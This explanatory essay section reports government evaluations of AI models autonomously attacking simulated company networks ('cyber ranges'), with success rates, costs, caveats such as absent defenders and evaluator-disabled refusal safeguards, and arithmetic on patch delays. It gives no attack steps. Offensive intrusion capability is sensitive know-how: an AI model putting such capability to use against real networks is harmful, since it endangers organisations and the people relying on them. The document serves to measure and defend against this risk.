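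Finding a flaw is only one step in a cyberattack. AISI tests whether AI can carry out a whole attack on a *cyber range*, a simulated network built for testing. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI thinks a person would need about 20 hours to finish it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model completed the range in six of ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still do better by at least that much about 18 percent of the time by chance. But it also completed a second range,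 "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed, so it probably was better.

By December AISI had a much harder range, "Zero Energy", built with the security company SpecterOps. It had stronger protections and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The table includes the run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

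| Range | Month of report, 2026 | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
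| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, and cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and said the models solved it the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI saw no evidence that progress would slow, and called its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

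Nobody was defending any of these networks. The two earlier ranges had no security staff or defensive software, and the models started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy did have automated protection on its machines, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways it was easier than a real target. Neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion, AISI had switched off one of the standard Windows protections for technical reasons, and a setup error let the models start further inside the network than intended. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that make the models refuse such work.

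Other tests suggest that the missing defenders matter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. Astra's average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100 percent, up from Sol's 85 percent, and at simulated network attacks it was 100 percent, up from 94 percent. At evading detection, which an undefended range barely tests, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51 percent. Irregular also recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

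Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that he said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

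The ranges provide little evidence about whether flaws are sparse, because the models' 23 successful runs on Zero Energy could have used the same route each time or 23 different ones. AISI's builders could close a single route in an afternoon, but 23 different routes would suggest that five months of work had left many more.

### The delay before a fix arrives

When Mozilla fixes a flaw, the next version of Firefox no longer has it, but older copies stay vulnerable until their users update. Attackers can study a published fix to work out what was wrong. Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly.

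On average, the number of known flaws open on a system is the number of fixes released per day multiplied by the number of days the owner takes to install each one. Suppose that AI raises the number of security fixes an organisation's software receives from 500 a year to 5,000.

| Average time to install a fix | Open flaws, 500 fixes a year | Open flaws, 5,000 fixes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 41 | 411 |
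| 7 days | 10 | 96 |
| 1 day | 1.4 | 14 |
| 6 hours | 0.3 | 3.4 |

An organisation that still took a month to install fixes would have ten times as many known flaws open as before, even though its software was improving. To keep that number from rising, it would have to install fixes ten times faster. This supports the NCSC's advice to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. The table treats every flaw as equally useful to an attacker, which exaggerates the danger, since most can't do much harm alone.

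People still have to write, review and test each fix. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and its engineers described long days over several months. Skilled staff therefore complement AI on the defender's side, as munitions do on the attacker's. AI may take over more of this work, and Mozilla plans to have it check new code as developers add it.

Defenders with early access to the best models have a head start, though most organisations never had that access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only a few organisations, including Mozilla, before any attacker could buy it. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027, because these trail the leading models by about four to six months. In 2025, AISI estimated the lag at six to ten months. An organisation that needs half a year to fix its systems would use up the whole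 head start.

Attackers may already be gaining. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. This fits the first half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, but the rise may also be partly due to victims becoming better at recognising AI's involvement or quicker to report it. The second half, when more searching helps the defender, may arrive at different times for different defenders. A browser maker with its own security team could be close to running out of serious flaws, while a small water company whose software nobody has checked is still at the stage where more searching helps the attacker.

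The software flaws most like Soviet cities are those in old equipment that can't be fixed, because they remain targets for as long as the equipment is in use. The NCSC found that energy companies and other critical industries still rely on systems that nobody designed to be connected to the internet, some of which can't take modern fixes. It advises owners to take such systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them. That puts the systems out of reach of most attackers, but the owner loses whatever the connection provided. An army could protect a targeting system like Maven in the same way, but Maven is useful mainly because it connects so many sources and users.
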